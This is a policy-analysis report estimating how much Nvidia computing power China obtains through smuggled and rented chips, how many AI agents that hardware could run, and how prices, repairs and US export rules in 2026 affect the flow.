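China probably gets at least as much computing power from renting chips abroad as from smuggling them, though estimates of the rented amount vary even more. King (2026) estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The lower bound is almost exactly Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

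King's upper bound is what remains of the world's chips after several subtractions:

1. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 through 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the chips that cloud companies set aside for leading US labs leaves about 11 million.
4. Removing other buyers that don't appear to rent out chips leaves about 9 million.

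Chinese companies could be renting 9 million H100e only if they were the sole customers for this capacity, which King does not think is likely. The lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. But journalists miss some rentals, just as they miss some smuggling.

ChinaTalk tries to correct for the missing rentals by starting with known projects, such as the data centers that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and applying a multiplier to account for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty is a single cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is about 60% more than the median smuggled stock, but the ranges overlap enough that smuggling could still be the larger source.

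A single rental can provide as much computing power as many smuggling cases combined. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. These chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100e or a little more. All the smuggling cases in Epoch AI's tally other than Supermicro and Megaspeed add up to 28,000 H100e.

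Some chips could be counted as either smuggled or rented abroad. Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips count as smuggled if they went to China, but if they are in Malaysia, Chinese customers may be renting them. Reclassifying all of them would move about 111,000 H100e between the two categories without changing how much computing power China can use.

Smuggled and rented chips total 1.3 million to 1.7 million H100e, based on the median estimate for smuggling and either King's lower bound or ChinaTalk's median for rentals. This combined capacity is 7% to 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. More than half of the combined capacity may be in buildings whose operators know who their customers are.

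### The shares in late 2026

Chip production has grown so fast that the smuggled stock of 2025 is now a much smaller part of the total. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. At that rate, TPUs alone add as much computing power every month as the median estimate for the entire smuggled stock.

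Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the leading makers' total, according to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics. That puts the total at about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold per year. If that growth continued through 2026, the world's stock reached about 42 million H100e by the end of September and will reach about 53 million by the end of December. Li's 2.6-fold growth rate gives almost the same year-end total, 52 million.

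The smuggled share at the end of 2026 depends on how many chips arrived during the year:

| Smuggled stock at the end of 2026 | H100e | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling in 2026 | 660,000 | 1.2% |
| Epoch AI's median plus suspicious imports in 2026 | 1.09 million | 2.1% |
| SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts | 1.3–1.7 million | 2.5–3.2% |

The middle row adds the $11 billion of server imports that SemiAnalysis found suspicious, after allowing for licensed H200s and assuming all the rest held B200s. It is probably the best of the three estimates, though a rough one. To keep a 3.3% share, smugglers would have had to bring in about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's median for 2025. These are shares of arithmetic capacity, and the shares would be lower for inference with very large models.

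Smuggled chips' share of the computing power inside China has probably changed much less, because China's other sources grew slowly too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia's sales grew at the same rate as the industry's, 4% would be about 870,000 H100e. Adding that and the roughly 40,000 licensed H200s to the earlier stock gives about 2.3 million H100e of lawful and domestic chips. If 1.09 million H100e of smuggled chips had arrived by the end of the year, they would still make up about a third of the total inside China. Including the smaller Chinese chipmakers' 2026 production would lower that share somewhat.

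The smuggled chips' share of the world's inference capacity also depends on what the other chips are doing. If half of the world's computing power goes to training and all of the smuggled chips do inference, a 2% share of the chips is a 4% share of the inference. If governments capped inference at a tenth of the world's capacity, 1.09 million hidden H100e would equal 21% of the permitted amount.

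### From chips to tokens

DeepSeek V4 Pro is useful for estimating how much work the chips could do because it is a large Chinese open-weight model that has been tested on many kinds of chips. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them for each token. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, each B200 generates 255 tokens per second, split among several users who each receive 75 tokens per second. Each request in this test has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

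If the whole median stock consisted of B200s, the calculation would be:

1. 660,000 H100e ÷ 2.5 = 264,000 B200s
2. 264,000 × 255 tokens per second = 67 million tokens per second
3. 67 million × 86,400 seconds per day = 5.8 trillion tokens per day

The low and high estimates of the stock give 2.6 trillion and 14 trillion. The chips would also read about eight times as many tokens as they wrote. These figures assume the chips run day and night in well-tuned servers.

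Some published token counts include input, which can make them far higher without the chips doing any more work. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200* reports 43,743 tokens per second for a B200. At that rate, the smuggled stock would handle about a quadrillion tokens per day. The test replays recordings of coding agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. The server caches most of this history and doesn't need to process it again, but the count includes it each time.

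Output per second is about the same in both tests. Among the DeepSeek requests that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. At that ratio, 43,743 tokens per second would include about 200 tokens of output, close to the 255 in the simpler test. An estimate of how many tokens smuggled chips could process per day therefore means little unless it separates output from cached input.

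### From tokens to agents

If every agent wrote nonstop at 75 tokens per second, the 67 million tokens per second would support about 900,000 agents. Real agents often stop to wait for a program to run, a file to load or a person to answer, and other agents can use the chip in the meantime.

Quilici and colleagues captured these pauses by recording 393 coding sessions at their own company and replaying them on different chips. In one test, eight B200s served 196 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 25 per chip. At that rate, 264,000 B200s could serve 6.5 million agents. Each would average only about 8 tokens per second, because it would spend most of its time waiting for a tool, a person or its turn on the chip. At this load, the servers were short of memory and had moved some of the agents' cached histories to slower memory, so 6.5 million is close to the most this setup could handle.

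Older chips can serve far fewer agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that also replays coding sessions but counts only the agents a system can serve at a set speed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that each agent works through its steps in order, pausing for up to five seconds when it uses tools. NVIDIA reports that an H200 could serve 1.4 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, while each chip in a GB300 rack could serve 57.5. If all 660,000 H100e were H200s, they could serve about 920,000 agents.

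The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H200. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. But Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could serve this model to only a few users at a time, because it doesn't have enough memory for many long histories.

The actual smuggled stock mixes newer and older chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the similar B300s, and nearly all the rest of the stock consists of H100s, H200s and A100s. At 25 agents for each of the 140,000 newer chips and 1.4 for each of the 326,000 older ones, the stock could run about 3.9 million agents. This figure is rough because it combines two tests with different rules. The newer chips would run almost nine-tenths of the agents, although they supply only about half of the computing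 power.

The number of agents the smuggled chips could run depends much more on how many are B200s than on their total computing power in H100e. If only a quarter of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s, the stock would have about 16% less computing power and could run about 40% fewer agents.

### Which assumption matters most

| Assumption | Agents per chip | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s, with pauses | 25 | 6.5 million |
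| Qwen3.5 on B200s, writing nonstop | 17 | 4.4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s, with pauses | 1.4 | 920,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s, writing nonstop | 3.4 | 900,000 |
| Kimi K3 on B200s, with pauses | 1.2 | 310,000 |

Each row converts all 660,000 H100e into one type of chip. Using the low estimate of the smuggled stock would multiply every row by 0.44, and using the high estimate would multiply it by 2.4, a 5.5-fold spread.

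The choice of model changes the result by more than that. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, too many to fit on one B200 server. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300* showed about 19 agents sharing what was probably a pair of B200 servers, with each agent getting 53 tokens per second. That is about 1.2 agents per chip, a twentieth of the number for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3.5, by contrast, has a quarter as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro and generates almost five times as many tokens per second on the same chip.

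The lower figures are probably more relevant to concerns about AI research outside a cap. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. If useful research takes a model of that size, the smuggled stock could support hundreds of thousands of agents, not millions. Estimates based on cheap models can be very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run worldwide if they all used such models.

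The speed of each agent affects how much a chip can process almost as much as the choice of model does. Raising each agent's speed from 91 to 227 tokens per second cuts a B200's total throughput with DeepSeek V4 Pro by a factor of 11. A chip is most efficient when it processes many users' tokens together, but larger batches make each user wait longer. A developer running thousands of experiments in parallel could accept slow agents, while one whose next experiment depended on the last result would run fewer, faster agents.

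Software improvements can change these figures within months. In August 2026, a B200 running Kimi K3 processed 3,976 tokens per second at about 50 tokens per second per user. By November, the same chip processed 5,834 tokens per second, 47% more, at a slightly higher speed per user. Smuggled chips can benefit as much as legal ones, since many of the improvements are in free, open-source programs.

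Most of these assumptions affect legal chips in the same way, so they change the number of agents without changing the smuggled share. If every chip in the world ran a smaller model, smuggled chips could run many more agents, but their share of the total would still be a few percent. The mix of chips is the exception, because software can't turn H200s into a GB300 rack.

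## Whether smuggled chips can run advanced models at scale

Smuggled chips can run advanced models, and loan records, repair shops and prices all suggest that Chinese companies use them to do so. But some of the chips are in transit, broken, or in groups too small for large-scale inference. Probably 40% to 70% of the smuggled computing power at the end of 2025 was usable for that purpose. That would be 260,000 to 460,000 of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate.

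Nvidia argues that data centers built from smuggled hardware are a "losing proposition" on both engineering and financial grounds. The engineering argument depends on what a large model needs to run, and the financial argument depends on what else a Chinese company could buy.

### What a large model needs

A model's weights have to fit in the chips' own memory, because fetching them from elsewhere for every token would be far too slow. Large models are commonly stored at four bits (half a byte) per weight. At that size, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 0.8 terabytes (TB) and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion take up 1.4 TB. The server also needs memory for the history of each user's session.

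| Server with eight chips | Memory (TB) | Servers per copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Servers per copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) or H100 | 0.64 | 2 | at least 3 |
| H200 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| B200 | 1.4–1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B300 | over 2 | 1 | 1 |

Chips that share a model exchange results many times for every token, so they also need fast links. Inside a server, an H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other chips, and a B200 can send 900. A typical network card between servers, Nvidia's ConnectX-7, carries about 50 gigabytes per second. A model can be split across servers, but this is slower and requires good networking.

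Electricity is not much of an obstacle in China. Running all the chips in the median estimate would take roughly 0.9 gigawatts, including cooling, and China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. Eight-chip servers can also be air-cooled, while Nvidia's 72-chip racks need liquid cooling and draw well over 100 kilowatts each, more power than many older buildings can supply.

Software is an even smaller obstacle. Anyone can download Nvidia's drivers, and free programs can run open-weight models. Owners without Nvidia's support have to diagnose problems themselves, which is much harder for a drone distributor than for an AI company with its own engineers.

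### Why scattered servers suit inference better than training

Chip failures interrupt a large training run far more often than a small inference server. Industry sources in China say an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a republished Reuters report. At that rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would lose 5 to 14 chips every day, and each failure could halt the run until engineers replaced the chip and restarted from the last saved copy. A single eight-chip server doing inference would stop once every three to eight months.

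Distance is also less of a problem for inference. A company with servers in ten buildings can send each request to whichever server is free, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes little difference to a coding agent that works for an hour.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. Scattered servers can generate the trial answers, but the developer has to keep sending them updated weights. Sending DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.8 TB over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 minutes, which is tolerable if the updates are hours apart but not if they are minutes apart.

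Scattering servers across different sites stops working when one copy of the model doesn't fit in one server. The owner then needs two or more servers in the same building, joined by fast network cards. Two H200 servers in different cities can each run DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they can't usefully share a copy of Kimi K3. Even where a very large model fits, each chip does less work than it would in a 72-chip rack.

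### Whole servers and the sizes of orders

Most smuggled chips seem to arrive in complete servers, a form that suits inference. Nanos and colleagues found average import values that match the price of a complete AI server and are more than ten times the price of a single chip. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports that B200 systems sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000 in 2025. According to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*, sellers called these systems "plug-and-play" and offered to demonstrate them by connecting them to an existing data center.

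Some chips arrive on individual cards. Judging from online listings that Grunewald and Fist collected in late 2024, about 70% of the advertised chips were in servers and 30% were on cards. A buyer can put cards into an ordinary server, but the links between the cards are usually slower. The share on cards has probably fallen since, because smugglers have moved to B200s, which Nvidia sells only as part of larger systems.

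Orders range from dozens of chips to several thousand. Even small orders are useful for inference. A buyer of 300 B200s would have about 37 servers, each able to run a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together they could serve about 7,500 coding agents at the rates described earlier.

Some buyers have planned much larger sites. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Each site would average about 3,200 chips, enough for serious training if they are well networked. These were only plans, and the firms had no licenses to buy the chips.

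There is less evidence that smugglers can supply 72-chip racks in large numbers. Loan documents from November 2026 place one GB300 NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Jensen Huang had called this kind of system too big to smuggle.

Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. How it got from there to Shanghai is unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). So at least one rack reached Shanghai, but one sample is poor evidence of a steady supply.

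### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia's argument about servicing is strongest on repairs. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so their owners depend on independent shops.

In mid-2025, about a dozen companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, according to BNN Bloomberg. One handled up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for up to 256 servers that could simulate a customer's data center. Another, which had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, could fix up to 200 a month. The work included replacing fans and broken parts and diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, also found shops that salvaged components from the dead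 boards of banned chips, which gives them a source of spare parts that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

It is less clear whether the shops can keep up as the chips age. If all dozen companies were as large as one of these two, they could repair 29,000 to 72,000 chips a year. The 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would eventually need 93,000 to 233,000 repairs a year if each chip needed one every two to five years. China's lawfully bought A100s and H800s need repairs too. The industry would have to grow, possibly several-fold, and learn to fix B200s as well as H100s. It was growing quickly in 2025, and customers would have a strong reason to pay for more capacity.

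The boom in repairs is also indirect evidence that the chips are in use. The same industry sources said that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, raising failure rates. Some of those A100s were probably bought lawfully before the controls. There is little other data on how heavily the smuggled chips are used, so nobody can say with confidence how many sit idle.

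### Whether the hardware loses money

Repairs add little to the cost of smuggled chips. One repair shop charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, and another charged about 10% of the chip's original price. If a chip needs one repair every two to five years, the 10% charge averages 2% to 5% of that price per year. The gray-market markup is much larger, at about 50% for B200 servers in 2025 and nearly 100% for B300 servers in 2026.

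A disputed rental contract shows how an owner could still make money. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 B300 servers. Their owner, Lingmeixin, borrowed $30 million to buy them, about $940,000 each. The documents put the rental at $64.8 million, about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% above the going US rate.

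At the US rate, the same contract would have brought in about $450,000 per server, less than half of what Lingmeixin borrowed for each one. At the price in the documents, it brings in more than twice the loan. Smuggled servers may well lose money for anyone who has to charge US prices but make money in a country where customers can't buy the chips legally.

A Chinese AI company would compare a smuggled B200 with the other chips it can get, such as Huawei's, rather than with a legally purchased B200. Because servers are expensive on the gray market, few owners are likely to leave working ones switched off.

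Nvidia's "losing proposition" claim is stronger if it refers to competing with the largest American data centers. A company that pays double for its chips, repairs its own hardware and lacks 72-chip racks will spend more per token than those data centers do. It can still run advanced models, and a developer that mainly wants to avoid an inference cap might accept the higher cost.

### Reported users

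The most prominent allegation of training on smuggled chips concerns DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using "several thousand" smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Tom's Hardware, the report cited six unnamed sources. The chips allegedly came through "phantom" data centers of the kind described earlier. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, described the report as unverified. If the report is correct, smuggled hardware is good enough for serious training as well as inference, even after it has been dismantled and rebuilt.

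US officials have made a similar allegation about Moonshot. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," probably for training. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

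According to the financing documents reported in November, Moonshot's 32 rented servers are in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records after Bloomberg asked about them. Nvidia said that the companies involved were not its customers and received no support from it. At eight chips per server, the contract covers 256 chips. They could run Kimi K3 for a few hundred agents or more, but they are far too few to have trained it.

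Moonshot probably relies more on chips abroad. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* describes a deal to rent chips in Indonesia, worth more than twice the Qingyang contract, which Moonshot abandoned after the US rule of November 2026. The Business Times reports that if Moonshot loses all access to computing overseas, it expects at least 12 months between major releases instead of the usual six. Moonshot would not expect such a long delay if smuggled chips could easily replace the rented ones.

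The allegation about Alibaba is weaker. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report from May 2026 that US officials suspect smugglers sent Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand. The company is not a defendant in any of the prosecutions described earlier. It also reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, with the Malaysian business as collateral. But Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, so these ties do not show that any of the hardware went to China.

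Other evidence identifies a place or a network but not the user. In October 2026, an Israeli security firm called Lava detected 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, but could not tell where they were. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Thirty-two chips is a tiny number, but chips that an outsider can detect over a network are at least installed and connected.

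The Shanghai data center with the GB300 rack also has servers with H200s. A company there listed 32 of them when it took out a loan in late 2025, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). That was before BIS opened the license route for H200s, so the chips were most likely smuggled.

Reuters found older leases at the same site, including one for 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of 989 petaflops. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) notes that the records do not show whether the chips were barred from export. The speed is just under one petaflop per chip, which matches both the H100 and the H800, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s until late 2023.

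A separate inventory at the site listed more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards. AI servers of that generation usually have one such card per chip, so the inventory suggests a cluster of up to about 10,000 chips. Running separate copies of a model that fits in one server doesn't require that much networking, so the buyer probably planned to train models or run very large ones.

### How much of the stock is usable

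Smuggled chips count as large-scale inference capacity only if they are installed and working, are in servers that can run a large model, and are controlled by someone who has at least a few hundred of them. The table gives a plausible range for each condition at the end of 2025.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, not in transit or in a seller's stock | 75–95% | Mostly judgment |
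| Working on a given day | 80–98% | Repair shops' accounts; repair times are a guess |
| In a suitable server | 80–95% | Mostly evidence from prices, listings and indictments |
| Held by an operator with a few hundred chips or more | 70–95% | Reported order sizes, extended by judgment |

The range for installed chips allows for delays in delivery and installation. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, about 40,000 H100e arrived each month, so a two-month delay would keep 12% of the stock out of use. Unsold servers would increase that share.

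Few of the chips were due for repair, since most had been in China for less than two years. The estimate goes as low as 80% because one broken chip can idle the other seven in its server. If repairs took a month and chips failed as often as the industry sources say, a server would be out of service 12% to 25% of the time. An owner with spare parts would have much less downtime.

Multiplying the four low figures gives 34% and multiplying the four high ones gives 84%, but the four are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Treating them as independent 90% intervals gives the range of about 40% to 70%, with a middle value a little over half, or roughly 350,000 H100e. The number of smuggled chips is much more uncertain, and including that uncertainty widens the range to 150,000–850,000 H100e.

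The last condition matters less for an inference cap, because three servers are enough to run a large model. Dropping it raises the middle value to about 65%. But a model as large as Kimi K3 would run mainly on the B200s and B300s. If about 60% of the 140,000 B200s and B300s in the median stock were usable, they could support around 100,000 agents on a model of that size.

This discount should apply only partly to the smuggled chips' share of the world's capacity, because the world total also includes lawful chips that are broken or waiting to be installed. Only the extra losses from smuggling, such as slower repairs and smaller clusters, reduce that share.

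## How quickly the flow could grow or shrink

The flow of smuggled chips into China roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, from about 159,000 H100e to 480,000, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would bring in 100,000 H100e in two and a half months and a million in about two years. Trade data suggest a similar rate in 2026, although authorities exposed several networks that year. Meanwhile, the price of a leading Nvidia server in China rose from slightly above the US price to more than five times the US price.

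### How long it would take to bring in a million H100e

The flow averaged about 13,000 H100e a month in 2024 and 40,000 a month in 2025. Stronger chips explain slightly more than half of the growth. The number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while the average chip went from 0.94 to 1.71 H100e as smugglers switched to B200s. Another generation of chips could raise the total again without more servers crossing the border. But NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 chips, and smugglers have preferred smaller machines.

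One network can move chips very quickly for a short time. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025. That is roughly 29,000 H100e, or nearly 10,000 a week. A year at that pace would total 500,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025.

The network almost certainly did not sustain that pace. If it had, it would have shipped all $2.5 billion of servers in the case within 15 weeks, but the purchases were spread over two years. Even if every server went to China, the flow averaged only about 70,000 H100e a year, a seventh of the peak rate. The three weeks show how fast an established network can ship servers it already has, but getting them takes longer.

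The table shows how long it would take to bring in a given amount of computing power at different rates. The low and high rates for 2025 are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| Rate | H100e per year | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, median | 159,000 | 7.5 months | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 2025, low | 189,000 | 6 months | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 2025, median | 480,000 | 2.5 months | 12.5 months | 2.1 years |
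| Supermicro peak, sustained | 500,000 | 2.4 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 2025, high | 1.29 million | 4 weeks | 4.7 months | 9 months |

These times are for the whole market. A single company would need longer because it would have to outbid everyone else. If only about half of the computing power is usable for large-scale inference, as estimated above, reaching a given usable capacity would take roughly twice as long.

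Someone in China could also buy chips that are already there instead of smuggling in more. A sixth of the median estimate of the stock at the end of 2025 is more than 100,000 H100e. For a government that can requisition chips, the existing stock matters more than the flow, at least for the first few hundred thousand.

### What happened when the H20 ban began

How fast chips flow depends mainly on how much more buyers in China will pay, how many chips smugglers can get abroad, and how strictly governments enforce the rules. The closest thing to an experiment came in April 2025, when the US government stopped sales of the H20.

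The gray market responded quickly. The Financial Times found $1 billion of sales over about three months. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. It is unclear whether gray-market sales recovered after China itself restricted H20 imports.

The timing fits the idea that buyers turn to smugglers when they lose a legal supply. But the B200 was becoming widely available in the same months, so some of the increase might have happened without the ban.

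Smuggling also replaced a much smaller share of the lost inference capacity than of the lost computing power. China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban. If those sales were spread evenly over five quarters, China lost about 300,000 H20s per quarter, or 45,000 H100e of computing power. The chips in the Financial Times report came to about 44,000 H100e, but there were only about 24,000 of them, with roughly an eighth of the lost H20s' total memory bandwidth. Even if the newspaper found only a third of the trade, smugglers replaced less than half of the lost bandwidth.

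### Prices in 2026

A server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 in the United States, and its price in China rose roughly fivefold during 2026. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) reports that Chinese dealers told the Financial Times in June that the price had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), lists prices quoted in Shenzhen from April to October. Two later figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report, and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

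| Date in 2026 | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the new year | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.1 | TechNews |
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 | Caijing |
| June | over 8 million yuan | over $1.2 million | over 2.2 | TechNews |
| September | over 15 million yuan | over $2.2 million | over 4 | Caijing |
| October 10 | over 17 million yuan | over $2.5 million | over 4.6 | Caijing |
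| End of October | over 20 million yuan | over $3.0 million | over 5.4 | AsiaOne |
| Late November | – | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 | Ferreira |

(The conversions use 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The figure for the end of October is for servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.)

Most of these are asking prices, and many of the offers may not be real. Caijing followed a trader who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300 servers and had not closed a deal two months later. Outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 other middlemen but not the owner. The closest he came to a deal was with a seller who would sell one server only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for future delivery. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners were trying the same trade.

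Recorded sales are rarer and suggest lower prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a procurement result from October 21 that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. Eight cards would cost 3.5 million yuan at that price, while dealers were asking more than 6 million for a complete H200 server. The rest of the server accounts for part of the difference. Even this recorded price is about twice what the chip costs abroad.

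Older chips became expensive too. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that by June, servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Many of those servers were already in China before the controls, so difficulty smuggling chips in can't be the direct cause. Buyers who couldn't get newer chips were probably bidding for what was available. James also found buyers repurposing gaming chips.

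### What the premium does to a smuggler's risk

A high premium makes it harder to stop smuggling by seizing shipments. Suppose a smuggler pays the US price for every server and loses the whole cost of any that authorities seize. The share that has to arrive for the smuggler to break even is:

break-even share = price abroad ÷ price in China

In 2025, when B200 servers sold for about 50% above the US price, smugglers needed two-thirds of their shipments to arrive to break even, so seizing more than a third would have made the trade unprofitable. At $3 million for a B300 server, they need only 18% to arrive, so authorities would have to seize more than four-fifths.

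The formula leaves out brokers' fees, shipping and false paperwork, all of which raise the break-even share. If the real selling price is half of what dealers ask, the share doubles to 37%. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, which probably deters someone like a company co-founder much more than the loss of a server. Higher premiums mainly attract people who have less to lose or live where US prosecutors can't reach them. Two of the four defendants in the Supermicro case are fugitives.

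Prices can rise because demand is strong or because supply is short, so rising prices alone don't show whether more or fewer chips are arriving. In the 2026 import data, Nanos and colleagues found $11 billion of suspicious server imports, which would be about 430,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's median for 2025, and other routes would add to it. So the flow probably held steady or grew through most of 2026, and demand grew faster.

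### The supply of chips abroad

Smugglers have plenty of chips to divert from the rest of the world. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. The suspicious imports for all of 2026 equal about a tenth of that quarter's revenue.

Smugglers are limited largely by the number of companies abroad that can place a large order without arousing suspicion, but new companies of this kind can appear quickly. Megaspeed, for example, was founded only in 2023.

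A second source is hardware already running in foreign data centers, whose owners may want to sell if they lose their Chinese customers. If smugglers obtained a tenth of the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent, that would equal two and a half months of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

### Arrests, seizures and blacklists

US prosecutors announced at least four new smuggling cases in 2026, and the Supermicro case alone could have noticeably reduced the flow. If all $2.5 billion of servers in that case reached China, the network supplied about a fifth of the computing power smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Its customers would then have had to find other suppliers, and imports in 2026 suggest that many did.

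Prosecutions can come two years or more after shipments, so people moving chips today may not face charges until 2028. Until then, arrests over older shipments mainly affect how dealers judge the risk.

Governments along the route have also begun to act. Singapore is prosecuting alleged diverters for fraud, and Malaysia stopped a $12.2 million shipment in October 2026. That shipment was worth only about 0.1% of the year's suspicious imports, so authorities would need hundreds of similar seizures to deter smugglers at current prices.

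On November 23, 2026, the US government added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred.

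The listing had reportedly been stalled for months, according to Rhodium Group. Such delays matter because a network can move 29,000 H100e in three weeks. A listing also applies only to named companies and aliases, so the people behind a blocked company can try again with a new company.

### The Commerce Department's November rule

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts the two main ways Chinese companies get American chips without permission. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

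To curb smuggling, the rule requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

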